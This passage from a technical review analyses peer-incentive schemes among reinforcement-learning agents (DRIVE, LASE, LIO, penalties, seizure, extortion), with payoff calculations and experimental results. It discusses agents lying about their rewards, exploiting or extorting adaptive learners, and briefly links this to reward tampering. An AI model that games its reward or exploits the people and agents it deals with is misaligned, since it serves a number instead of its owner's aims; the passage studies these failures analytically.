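A fixed token suits one scale of reward. Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange) to do without a fixed value by having agents exchange differences between their rewards. At each step:

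1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward so far in the current epoch, a batch of episodes between policy updates, and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it sent from its own.

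Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting and agent 2 keeps cooperating, so they get 0 and −3. Agent 1 sends 0, agent 2 sends back −3, and the exchange leaves agent 1 with −3 and agent 2 with 0. DRIVE has swapped T and S, and the pair's total is still −3. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, because it brings −1 instead of −3 with a cooperator and 0 instead of −2 with a defector. If both agents always make the same move, their rewards don't differ and they transfer nothing, so DRIVE is budget-balanced in all four outcomes.

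The agents fully swap rewards only when one constantly exploits the other. In general, a lone defector ends the step with its partner's average reward, because the transfer adds the difference between that average and T to the defector's payoff of T. If agent 1 has defected alone in one round out of ten and both agents have cooperated in the rest, agent 2's average is −1.2. Agent 1 then gets −1.2 for defecting, only 0.2 less than for cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one lucky or unlucky step would not cause a large transfer, but this also means that an agent loses little by defecting occasionally.

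### Balance in larger groups

With more than two agents, DRIVE is no longer budget-balanced. Suppose one agent in a group of n defects and gets T, while the others all get S. The defector adds only the lowest response, so it loses T − S once. Each of the n − 1 cooperators gains T − S. If there are k defectors and every agent is a neighbour of every other, the same steps change the group's total by

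$$(n - 2k)(T - S).$$

The exchange adds reward when defectors are in the minority and removes it when they are in the majority. With one defector in a group of four and T − S = 3, it adds 6.

Adding up all the differences instead of taking the lowest would restore the balance, because each difference would raise one agent's reward by exactly as much as it lowered another's. Altmann and colleagues preferred the lowest because a sum or a mean would give the most exploited agent less influence. They prove that cooperation is the best choice for any number of agents if the game consists of separate two-player dilemmas and DRIVE runs separately in each. This setup is balanced, but their experiments with four agents in the coin game and twelve in Harvest do not use it.

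### Changing the scale of the rewards

To test DRIVE, Altmann and colleagues used four schedules to change the scale of the environment rewards during training. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs in the prisoner's dilemma, Harvest and two versions of the coin game. An agent normally gives up a reward of 1 by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and the table shows how each schedule changes this amount. The last two columns compare the amount with MATE's token of 1 and with LIO's cap of 3, assuming the cap stayed the same.

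| Change in rewards | Cost of cooperating | MATE's token | LIO's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 1 to 5 | Too small almost from the start | Too small from epoch 2,000 |
| Steps upwards | 10 to 14 | Too small throughout | Too small throughout |
| Exponential decay | 1 to 0.02 | Large enough | Large enough |
| Shrinking oscillation | Between 0 and 1 | Large enough | Large enough |

DRIVE cooperated about as well under the first three schedules as with unchanged rewards. Under the oscillation, its cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero and all the payoffs were almost equal, but it soon recovered. LIO maintained its cooperation in the four-agent coin game but became significantly less cooperative in the other games, and the oscillation had the largest effect on it. MATE maintained its cooperation only in Harvest under the steady rise. In some other cases, it did worse than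 learners with no incentives.

Cooperation failed under rising rewards because the incentives had become too small to make up for the reward an agent gives up by cooperating. Under decay and oscillation, agents stopped cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma even though MATE's token satisfied its condition throughout those runs. By the end of the decay, a token was worth more than 50 times what an agent gives up by cooperating. Agents decide when to exchange tokens from noisy estimates, so a few misdirected tokens of that size may have mattered more than the rewards of the game itself. If so, an incentive can be too large to support cooperation even when no agent is trying to exploit another.

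With unchanged rewards, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE. The two were the most cooperative methods in both coin games and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead. DRIVE's main benefit is that it does not need a new setting when the reward scale changes.

That benefit depends on every agent's rewards changing in the same way. Suppose a designer multiplied only agent 1's rewards by ten. Mutual cooperation would then give agent 1 a reward of −10 and agent 2 a reward of −1. Both agents would be doing as well as they expected, so both would send requests. DRIVE's two exchanges would then move 18 units from agent 2 to agent 1 in every round, as if the difference in units were unfairness.

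### False reports in DRIVE

DRIVE relies on agents to report their own rewards. Altmann and colleagues analyse what happens if they don't, though only in theory.

A defector that sends no request keeps T and leaves its partner with S. The paper argues that this advantage is not stable because the silent agent also gives up the benefits of later exchanges. But in the two-player dilemma those benefits are zero, since neither steady cooperation nor steady defection leads to a transfer. The paper concedes that no scheme based on self-reports can penalise an agent that defects and never sends requests.

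False responses can do more damage. DRIVE always uses the lowest response, so one agent that reports a difference of −100 can take 100 from the sender even if everyone else is honest. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false response could impose an unjustified penalty, but suggest that DRIVE still works if most responses are truthful. This is true when neighbours try to protect a defector, because a single honest response will be lower, but not when they exaggerate.

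An agent can also lie in its request. The paper considers requests that an agent sends when it has done worse than expected, and concludes that these have little effect. A false number is more serious. If both agents cooperate and each get −1, but agent 1 reports −11, agent 2 sends back 10, leaving agent 1 with 9 and agent 2 with −11. If agent 1 had reported 9 instead, agent 2 would have ended up with 9 and agent 1 with −11. By timing its lies, agent 1 could reward or fine any move agent 2 makes, and would keep the fines.

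DRIVE does not cap its incentives. When agents are honest, the rewards set the incentives to the right size, but a dishonest agent can make them as large as it likes. A designer could cap the differences that agents send, but this would bring back a number that has to fit the scale of the rewards.

### Sharing a fraction of one's own reward

LASE, the algorithm in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, limits gifts by taking them out of the giver's reward. To set a co-player's share, an agent estimates the value to itself of everyone's current actions. It subtracts the average value it would expect if that co-player had acted as the agent would have predicted and everyone else's actions were unchanged. It then divides the result by the range of values that the co-player could have caused. A negative share becomes zero, so LASE cannot take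 reward from co-players. In a group of N agents, no co-player can receive more than 1/(N − 1) of the giver's reward.

With two agents and two actions, if an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p and the partner does cooperate, the share is 1 − p. The incentive therefore shrinks as cooperation becomes more expected, reaching zero when cooperation is certain. This may be why two LASE agents in a prisoner's dilemma settled at a cooperation probability of about 0.93 instead of 1. In a single round with the payoffs from that experiment, cooperating and defecting become equally good when the share falls to one sixth, which happens when p is about 0.83.

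In a four-agent version of Cleanup, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples. The other three gave it larger shares than they gave each other. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, the group scored about 0.80 after gifts, compared with about 0.50 for agents trained to maximise the group's reward. In a separate test with scripted partners, a LASE agent gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that only picked apples. These results suggest that LASE protects the giver from partners that take without contributing.

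The recipient has less protection because its possible loss depends on how much the giver has. In a group of four, a giver with a reward of 90 could offer up to 30 for an action, even to a recipient that normally earns 5. However, budget balance means the giver loses those 30.

The limit can also be too tight, as in a ring of ten agents where each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. Each agent gets 3 when all cooperate and gains 1 by defecting. A LASE agent can pass at most a ninth of its 3, about 0.33, to the neighbour it depends on, which is much too little to offset the 1 that neighbour gains by defecting.

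Sharing a percentage has another weakness when rewards are negative. In Yang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, no payoff is above zero. If a LASE agent with a reward of −1 gave half of it to a partner for cooperating, the partner would receive −0.5, a penalty for cooperating. The LASE experiment avoided this by using payoffs between −0.2 and 1.2, but under percentage sharing a designer cannot shift all payoffs by a constant without changing the incentives.

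### The smallest share that resolves a dilemma

A cap on sharing should be high enough to allow cooperation, so it helps to know how much sharing cooperation requires in a given game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate this for agents that agree before play to exchange fixed shares of all their future rewards. Each agent keeps a proportion s and divides the rest equally among the others. The agents share losses in the same way as gains, and the exchange does not change the group's total reward.

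Let c be what an agent's cooperation is worth to its partner and d what it costs the agent. By defecting, an agent gains d but keeps only sd of it, and it loses its share of the partner's reward, (1 − s)c. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

$$s < \frac{c}{c + d}.$$

Willis and colleagues call this threshold the game's self-interest level. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, c is 2 and d is 1, so agents can keep up to two thirds of their rewards. This method could not make cooperation the best choice if a channel let agents exchange less than a third.

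The share of rewards that agents must give away often grows with the group. With n agents in a ring, equal sharing lowers the threshold to c/(c + d(n − 1)). If c is 3 and d is 1, ten agents could keep only a quarter of their rewards. But each agent in a ring is affected by only one neighbour, so if it pays only that neighbour, it can keep three quarters however large the ring is. Directing payments in this way does not help when everyone affects everyone else. The right limit on sharing depends on who affects whom, as well as on the size of the payoffs.

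Fixed shares leave little room for threats during the game, because no agent can raise or withhold a payment once play begins, but they may still be unfair. Willis and colleagues describe a dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns one player 9 and the other 3. The transfers that make cooperation the best choice for both can leave each with 6. The first player still does better than the 3 it would get from mutual defection, but it gives up a third of its earnings. Players may also refuse to agree to fixed shares. In the game of chicken, for example, a player that expects the other to yield has no reason to share anything.

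For games too complex to solve on paper, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the threshold by training agents. They first trained seven agents without sharing, which produced selfish behaviour, and then lowered in stages the proportion of its reward each agent kept. The threshold was the highest proportion at which the group's reward was statistically no worse than the best they measured.

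In Commons Harvest, a version of the apple game, the average group reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. In Clean Up, it rose from 4,173 when agents kept 29% to 4,613 when they kept 25%. Agents that had learned to be selfish had to share more than two thirds of their rewards before they cooperated fully. Agents that had only played alone also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more than the threshold, though more slowly. These estimates come from five training runs per setting, and Willis and colleagues note that longer training or more runs could change them.

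LASE agents gave away much less, about 35% of their rewards in Cleanup. Their gifts depended on what each co-player had just done, whereas fixed shares go to everyone regardless of what they do. Conditional gifts may therefore produce cooperation with a lower limit on giving, although the two experiments used different maps, group sizes and learning algorithms.

More sharing can slightly lower the group's reward, as it did in a mushroom-picking game that Willis and colleagues also tested. Some mushrooms in the game reward only the agent that eats them, and others reward the whole group. The group did best when one agent behaved selfishly, so the game was not a social dilemma by their definition.

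### The missing test

None of these experiments varied a cap and measured exploitation, so how much a cap protects recipients remains a matter of theory. Wang and colleagues varied the size of gifts in the stag hunt and measured how often agents learned to hunt together. Willis and colleagues varied the share that agents exchanged and measured the group's total reward. Altmann and colleagues changed the stakes while keeping MATE's token the same, and measured cooperation.

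A direct test would pair a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a game that offers both a helpful and a harmful change in behaviour. Researchers would raise the cap in steps past the reward the learner loses by making each change, and compare the learner's environment reward with what it gets without the incentive channel. They would need at least two versions of the game, one in which the learner loses more from the harmful change than from the helpful one, and one in which it loses less, because a cap can allow the helpful change and block the harmful one only in the first version.

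## Penalties: what the punisher pays and who is willing to pay

A cap protects a recipient only if the channel carries nothing but rewards, because the recipient can refuse a reward and be no worse off but cannot refuse a penalty.

An agent's guaranteed outcome is the highest average reward it can secure whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, this is −2, because a defector gets −2 at worst while a cooperator may get −3. If the partner can send rewards, the worst case is that it defects and sends nothing, so the guaranteed outcome stays at −2. If the partner can impose a penalty of 1.5 on any move, the guaranteed outcome drops to −3.5.

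In general, a penalty of size d can lower the guaranteed outcome by up to d per decision, while rewards from the same giver cannot lower it. The drop is smaller if the penalty applies only to some moves. For example, if a partner can penalise defection but not cooperation, the recipient can still guarantee −3 by cooperating, a drop of 1 instead of 1.5. Like rewards, penalties add up when several agents can send them.

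Rewards can still do harm. In Jackson and Wilkie's example of two competing firms, firm 1's promises cost firm 2 nearly two thirds of its profit. But the profit firm 2 could guarantee itself was zero even without them, since firm 1 could always flood the market. The promises made a bad outcome more likely, whereas a penalty can create outcomes worse than any in the original game.

### Free, costly and seizing penalties

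Suppose a penalty takes d from its target. The rules differ in what happens to the punisher:

| Rule | Punisher | Target | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free penalty | No change | Loses d | Falls by d |
| Costly penalty | Loses e | Loses d | Falls by d + e |
| Seizure | Gains d | Loses d | No change |

The charge rate, e/d, is −1 for a seizure because the punisher keeps what the target loses. Seizure is the only budget-balanced rule of the three.

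A cost restrains penalties much less than it restrains rewards, because a punisher pays each time the recipient refuses, while the giver of a reward pays each time the recipient complies. The harmful change from earlier gains the giver 0.5 and loses the recipient 1.5, so at a charge rate of 1, no reward for it benefits the giver. But a penalty of 1.6 for refusing would make the recipient comply, and the punisher would then pay nothing, even if each penalty cost it 1.6.

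If the recipient still refuses a share q of the time, the punisher benefits on average when

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,e,$$

where G is its gain from compliance. With the numbers above, q must be below about 24%. A costly penalty can therefore enforce a change that lowers the pair's joint reward by 1. The cost protects mainly those targets that are slow to give in. The punisher does have to carry out some penalties first, because learners respond to what they have experienced: in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), 77% of trained pricing agents undercut an opponent within four periods although its rule was to retaliate permanently.

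Under seizure, the punisher can gain more from refusal than from compliance. In the same example, the punisher would get 1.6 if the recipient refused and 0.5 if the recipient complied. The punisher could also seize 1.6 whatever the recipient did. The penalty would then transfer reward from the recipient to the punisher without giving the recipient an incentive to choose one move over the other.

Budget balance therefore limits coercion only if transfers must be voluntary payments by the giver. An agent that seizes reward gives up nothing, so unlike a fully charged giver, it need not weigh its own gain against the target's loss. A target with the same power could seize the amount back, much as a recipient can return a payment in Kolumbus and colleagues' two-player proof, but a target without that power could not. DRIVE's negative responses also become seizures when agents lie about their rewards.

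### The second-order dilemma

When punishing defectors lowers the punisher's own reward, all cooperators gain if somebody does it, but each would prefer that somebody else did. Researchers call this a second-order social dilemma, because it arises from the punishment that was supposed to solve the first one. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies how this second dilemma undermines cooperation between learning agents.

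The first game is played once by ten agents. Contributors pay 1 to add 3 to a public good. Defectors share the good without contributing, and nonparticipants take a fixed reward of 1 instead. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.35 per defector to take 2 from each. They therefore pay 0.175 per unit taken, which is a fairly low charge rate.

A punisher and a plain contributor get the same share of the good and differ only in the cost of punishing. In the notation above, the learning gradient for punishing minus the gradient for plain contributing is

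$$-e \sum_{j \neq i} \theta_j^D,$$

where θ_j^D is the probability that agent j defects. This is negative as long as anyone might defect, so learners drift from punishing to contributing. Without punishers, defectors do better than contributors, and once most agents defect, not participating is better still. Dong and colleagues found no starting population that ended in cooperation. Changing each parameter by 20% did not help.

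The second-order dilemma arises only when punishing lowers the punisher's own reward. With a free penalty, e is zero, so agents have no reason to start or stop punishing. Under seizure, e equals −d and the expression becomes positive, so agents learn to punish more.

One remedy is to have punishers penalise contributors who don't punish. In the one-shot game, this made cooperation stable from some starting points, and one of three plotted training runs reached cooperation. In longer games, agents would also have to learn this extra layer of punishment, and Dong and colleagues point out that it could create a higher-order dilemma.

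### Homophily as a remedy

Dong and colleagues proposed homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate with each other. Contributors and punishers already behave alike in the game itself, so the researchers made them more alike in whether they punish. In the one-shot model, the smaller of the two groups converts to the larger with a probability of 0.2. When almost everyone is a punisher, this conversion outweighs the cost of punishing, and cooperation is stable from more starting points than it is with penalties for not punishing. When contributors who don't punish are the larger group, conversion makes punishing rarer.

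For longer games, they trained each agent to choose a reward, a penalty or nothing for every other agent, at a charge rate of 0.1. An additional homophily term in training pushed agents with similar effects on the shared resource to give similar incentives. They tested this in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents and in Harvest with ten, using five random seeds, and report stable cooperation throughout. LIO learned to cooperate in Cleanup with three agents but did less well in the larger groups. Without the homophily term, group performance fell sharply, to below every baseline in Cleanup with five or ten agents.

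In the five-agent game, some agents first learned to reward those who cleaned the river, while others benefited without giving anything. The group's reward rose and fell during this period. Later, agents near the apples rewarded the cleaners and penalised agents that stood by the waste without cleaning it. By about 3.9 million steps, three agents were picking apples and rewarding the two that cleaned.

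These experiments show that agents can share the burden of providing incentives, but they provide less evidence about penalties, since the channel also carried rewards and the final arrangement seems to have relied mostly on them. The homophily term protects agents that punish from free-riders, but it doesn't distinguish good enforcement from bad or protect the agents being punished. If most harvesters penalised cleaners without cause, the term would push the remaining harvesters to do the same.

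### Letting the punisher keep the penalty

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021) used seizure to solve both dilemmas at once. At each step, an agent chooses its own move and can also name a move to penalise. If its partner has just made that move, the agent takes a fixed amount of the partner's reward for itself. Schmid and colleagues stress that these exchanges leave the total reward unchanged, and contrast them with LIO, in which the incentive is not an economic transaction.

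In their prisoner's dilemma, both agents get 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 1.5 and its partner gets −0.5. Ordinary Q-learners settled on mutual defection in some of the 100 runs of 4,000 steps. With seizures of 2, the best of the values tested, pairs consistently cooperated after about 500 steps.

This success is surprising because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game with seizures. If both agents cooperate, an agent collects nothing by penalising defection and 2 by penalising cooperation. Each agent would therefore do better to penalise cooperation, and its partner would then do better to defect.

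The payoffs imply a single equilibrium for one round. An agent has no preference about which move to name only if its partner cooperates half the time. Let y be the probability that an agent names cooperation. Its partner is indifferent between the two moves when

$$0.5 + 2y = 2(1-y),$$

which gives y = 0.375. In equilibrium, then, agents cooperate half the time, and more than a third of their penalties target cooperation. Schmid and colleagues found similar instability when they modelled a population of these strategies, which went round in cycles. They suggest that the learners may have settled on cooperation because they explored less and less as training went on.

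In larger groups, some agents penalise cooperation. Schmid and colleagues trained groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game, matching each agent with a random partner at every step. Cooperation exceeded 90% in all three group sizes, while agents without penalties cooperated little. With 64 agents and seizures of 160, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection, about 10 cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation.

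If every agent has one partner per step, a cooperator met an agent that penalised cooperation about 22% of the time and lost around 36 per step on average. A defector was penalised far more often, so cooperating was still the safer choice. But agents that penalised cooperation nearly always collected a penalty, while those that penalised defection rarely met a defector. The majority, which penalised defection, could have earned more by penalising cooperation instead, as in the two-agent game.

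The size of these seizures relative to the rest of the game is hard to judge, because the paper's formula implies that 64 cooperating agents would earn 64 in total, while the plots show group returns on a scale that runs into the thousands. In a separate test with 16 agents, Schmid and colleagues varied how many could penalise. Late in training, the agents that could penalise earned more than those that could not, however many of them there were. This gives agents a reason to use penalties.

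Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) later used this method as a baseline in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. The method did worse than an ordinary actor-critic method in three of four games, which they attribute to agents sacrificing reward from the environment to pursue income from penalties. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that agents gain from punishing others.

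### Punishing by rule

Tang and colleagues instead propose a method in which punishing another agent reduces the punisher's own reward. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce the punisher's reward. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely, and the penalty increases with that probability. The main experiments use a charge rate of 1, which means the punisher loses as much reward as the target.

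The agent punishes every defection at first. If penalties fail to reduce the target's defections, it punishes less often. A fixed rule sets how often it punishes, so the agent's policy cannot learn to free-ride on others' punishment. This removes the second-order dilemma because the designer has decided that every agent will help with enforcement. The policy might still learn to avoid punishing by keeping away from defectors, since agents can punish only what is within view.

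The method did best in all four test games, versions of the coin game, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and a berry-picking game. When Tang and colleagues replaced the networks' predictions with those of an untrained network, the group's environment reward fell from 24.6 to almost zero in the coin game and from 439 to 61 in the berry game. Removing the rule for giving up on ineffective penalties made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. Against scripted defectors, agents without that rule kept giving up reward to impose penalties that didn't work.

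In these networks, an action counts as defection if it reduces the punisher's own reward. That worked in these games because the selfish actions also harmed the group. In another game, the same agent might penalise a partner for something that helps everyone else. The target has some protection because the punisher gives up on penalties that don't work, so a target that resists for long enough receives fewer of them.

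### How cost and impact affect learners

Tang and colleagues also separately varied the cost to the punisher and the impact on the punished agent in a public goods game. Five agents can each contribute 1, and the pool triples before they share it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and so loses 0.4. If the four others each penalise a defector by d, contributing is better when 4d is greater than 0.4, or d is above 0.1. In simulations, penalties of 0.3 or more led to full cooperation at every cost up to 1.4. At 0.2, this happened only for costs up to 0.4. Agents cooperated even when the cost was nearly five times the impact, presumably because they could not choose to stop punishing.

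The payoff that punishers lose matters much more if agents can avoid the loss by defecting. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Defecting earned 0.1 more per game than cooperating, whatever the neighbour did. In each round, a cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, and it lost some payoff for each one it punished. The agents learned only whether to cooperate, not whether to punish, so these losses reduced the payoff from cooperating.

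Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. As penalties grew, cooperation rose smoothly when the cost of punishing was low, but jumped when the cost was high. At a cost of 0.4 per penalty, cooperation died out with penalties of 0.62 or less, a much worse result than with no punishment, but recovered to a high level with penalties of 0.63 or more.

The payoffs help to explain the jump. Suppose an agent has m cooperating neighbours, each penalty takes d from a defector, and the punisher pays e. Within a single round, cooperating is better on average if

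$$0.2\,\bigl[m\,d - (4-m)\,e\bigr] > 0.4.$$

With a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.525, this is true with three cooperating neighbours but not with two. Cooperators in a cluster support each other because a defector among them faces several punishers and each cooperator has few defectors to punish. With these values, Zhao and colleagues saw clusters of cooperators take over the grid in one run and disappear in another.

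The outcome also depended on earlier costs. With penalties of 1, Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost of punishing and then lowered it again. Over part of the range, the same cost produced high cooperation while costs were rising and almost none while they were falling. A designer who raises the cost slightly too far may therefore have to lower it well below its previous level to restore cooperation.

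### Cooperation and welfare in evolutionary models

Agents in evolutionary models tend to copy strategies that earn more, rather than learn from their own rewards. The second-order dilemma also arises in these models. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, a punisher earns less than a plain cooperator, and the difference equals the cost of punishing times the share of defectors.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a grid and varied cost and impact from 0 to 3. Cooperation was highest when the cost was low and the impact high. At a cost of 0.6, it died out with impacts of 0.4 and 1, but some survived with an impact of 3. At that impact, less than a third of the initial cooperation remained even when an outside institution also penalised defectors. The same cost and impact applied to peer rewards, so these figures don't isolate the effect of penalties.

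An institution can also pay for enforcement. In the same simulations, rewarding punishers, alone or together with peer rewarders, led to some of the highest levels of cooperation. Rewarding plain cooperators did not increase cooperation, and penalising punishers nearly eliminated it.

However, more cooperation does not always increase welfare. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) modelled 50 players who could give up 1 unit of payoff to punish, and varied the impact from 0 to 5. Larger impacts generally increased cooperation, especially when players copied successful strategies only loosely, and punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward. But welfare usually fell as the impact of punishment grew, while it generally rose with the impact of reward.

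Even occasional penalties can cancel much of what cooperators earn. Two cooperators together earn 2. A punisher and a defector together earn 1 before the penalty, and a penalty with an impact of 5 then removes 6, leaving them with −5. One such meeting cancels the earnings of two and a half cooperating pairs. Because players occasionally switch strategies at random, defectors never disappear for good in this model, and punishers have to keep giving up payoff to penalize them.

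Han and colleagues also modelled punishment by an institution that could take 3 units from defectors for every unit it spent. Welfare was highest with penalties of about 1.6, when roughly 80% of players cooperated. Larger penalties increased cooperation further but reduced welfare.

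## Exploiting a learner through rewards

An agent that can send rewards but not penalties can still leave a learner with less environment reward than before. This happened when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The LIO agent defected while the learner cooperated, and their joint reward settled near −3 per round.

### A channel that runs one way

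Only the LIO agent could send incentives in this experiment. It could make cooperation worth more to the learner than defection, but the learner could not do the same in return, so the LIO agent had no reason to cooperate.

Suppose the LIO agent defects and sends the learner 1.1 whenever the learner cooperates, slightly more than the 1 it loses by cooperating. Compared with mutual defection, the LIO agent's environment reward rises from −2 to 0, so it gains 2 if the incentive is free and 0.9 if it loses what it sends. In both cases, the learner's environment reward falls from −2 to −3, and the incentive brings its total to −1.9. The pair's combined environment reward rises from −4 to −3, halfway to the −2 of mutual cooperation.

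Budget balance therefore permits this outcome, because the giver gains more than the recipient loses. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1. A giver with free incentives does better by exploiting its partner, which gives it 0, while a fully charged giver does slightly worse, getting −1.1. The fully charged giver still has no reason to cooperate with this learner, because cooperating while sending the same incentive would leave it with −2.1. For the agents to reach mutual cooperation, the learner needs some way to reward the giver.

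Giving incentives did not reduce the giver's own reward in the experiment, so nothing kept the incentive close to 1. If it rose to the cap of 3, the learner's total would be −3 + 3 = 0, the same as the giver's. Anyone who looked only at training reward would conclude that the two agents were doing equally well.

### What the recipient's owner gets

Agents usually work for someone, so suppose a different company deployed each agent and each unit of environment reward stands for one euro of profit. The table compares mutual defection with three versions of the 1.1 incentive. In the third column, the training program subtracts the incentive from the giver's reward, but the companies exchange no money. In the last column, the giver's company also pays the recipient's company €1.10.

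| | Mutual defection | Free incentive | Charged in training only | Settled in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giver's training reward | −2 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Recipient's training reward | −2 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Giver's owner | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Recipient's owner | −2 | −3 | −3 | −1.9 |

The recipient's training reward is the same in all three versions, so it learns to cooperate in each, but its owner profits only in the last. An invented reward compensates the learning algorithm for cooperating but does not repay the euro its owner loses.

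The third column shows that budget balance inside a training program does not solve this problem. It gives the giver a reason to limit its offers, but the recipient's owner still loses as much as with a free incentive. The transfer can compensate the owner only if it consists of something the owner can use, such as money, computing time or a share of the apples. Kolumbus and colleagues assume this, since their agents pay each other on behalf of users who care about the payments.

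To address such misuse of incentives, Yang and colleagues suggest connecting their work with research on reward tampering, which mostly concerns agents that interfere with how their own reward is determined. In LIO, another agent changes the recipient's reward through a channel that the designer provided. In both cases, the agent learns to increase a number that no longer measures what its owner wanted.

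### Extorting a partner that adapts

LIO looks only one update ahead and rewards whatever behaviour benefits it. An agent that understands how its partner adapts can also dictate how they divide the benefits of cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers call this extortion. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts Press and Dyson's 2012 discovery that a player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs using a rule that depends only on the previous round.

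Their method is easiest to follow with 2 added to each payoff in the game above. Mutual cooperation then brings each player 1, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone −1. Suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 after a round in which its partner cooperated, and always defects after a round in which its partner defected. If the partner cooperates in a share q of rounds, the long-run averages are

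$$\text{extorter} = \tfrac{9}{7}q, \qquad \text{partner} = \tfrac{3}{7}q.$$

The extorter always gets three times as much as its partner. The partner still does best by always cooperating, which gives it about 0.43 per round instead of nothing. The extorter then gets about 1.29, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. A learner that takes at least the next round's reward into account will drift towards this outcome, because cooperating more always raises its reward.

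People also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Once the participants had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion outperformed generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer.

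Learning algorithms can find such strategies on their own. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), which introduced LOLA, describes the algorithm as a way to exploit a naive learner and predicts that others could exploit LOLA learners in turn. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained learning-aware agents on histories spanning many episodes. The agents' partners updated after every batch of episodes, and the agents' objective included the reward they collected after those updates, so an agent can learn to give up reward now to change what its partner does later. Against a naive learner, the best use of this ability is extortion. But when two learning-aware agents try to extort each other, both learn to cooperate more.

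### Extortion within a single episode

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* without building in any model of the partner's learning. Their agents learn on two timescales. Training changes an agent's parameters between episodes. Within an episode, the parameters stay fixed, but the agent uses the history of play to adapt to the partner it appears to be facing, which is called in-context learning.

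The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs used in the extortion example. Each agent met another learning agent in half of its training episodes and a fixed opponent in the other half. The fixed opponent was defined by five randomly chosen probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents did not know which kind of opponent they had, so they had to work it out from its moves.

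Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict upcoming actions, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and favours the actions that lead to more reward. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect if they trained without the simple opponents or received a description of their opponent at the start of each episode. In those cases, they didn't need to work out from play whom they were facing.

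To find out why the mixed training worked, Weis and colleagues separated it into stages. They first trained an agent only against the simple opponents, and it learned to find the best reply to each within an episode. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first agent by exploiting the way it adapted to its opponent's behavior.

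The PPI extorter collected about 0.9 per round, slightly less than mutual cooperation yields but more than its target received. The A2C extorter collected about 1.25, which is possible with these payoffs only if its partner averaged 0.5 or less. Weis and colleagues don't know whether A2C produced a better extorter or PPI produced a more resistant target. They describe the A2C agent's behaviour as irregular, more like a complex adversarial strategy than regular extortion.

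Finally, they let two extorters train against each other. The PPI agents moved to cooperation, both within episodes and over the course of training. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Continued learning matters because two copies of the fixed 5/7 rule would end up defecting permanently, since each returns only part of the other's cooperation. If both agents keep learning, each has a reason to cooperate more, because its partner makes cooperation more rewarding than defection.

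Weis and colleagues present vulnerability to extortion as useful because it leads to cooperation when both sides have it. Their second stage also shows the danger when only one side can learn to exploit it. The target could be exploited even with its parameters frozen, because it still adapted within each episode. The agents influenced each other only through moves in the game and could not send rewards. If a designer added peer incentives to the reward history that an in-context learner reads, those incentives could presumably also influence it within an episode, without a training update. None of these experiments tested the effect of adding such incentives.

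### How the charge affects extortion

The payoffs suggest how a reward channel would change an extorter's options, though this too is an inference. In this game, cooperating takes 1 from the agent that does it and gives 2 to its partner, so it works like an incentive with a charge rate of one half. To make a partner cooperate, an extorter has to return slightly more than 1 for each act of cooperation. It can do this by cooperating a little over half the time, by sending a fully charged incentive, or by sending a free one. In the limiting case where the return is exactly 1, the results per round are as follows.

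| How the extorter returns 1 | Extorter's total | Partner's environment reward | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating half the time | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully charged incentive | 1 | −1 | 0 |
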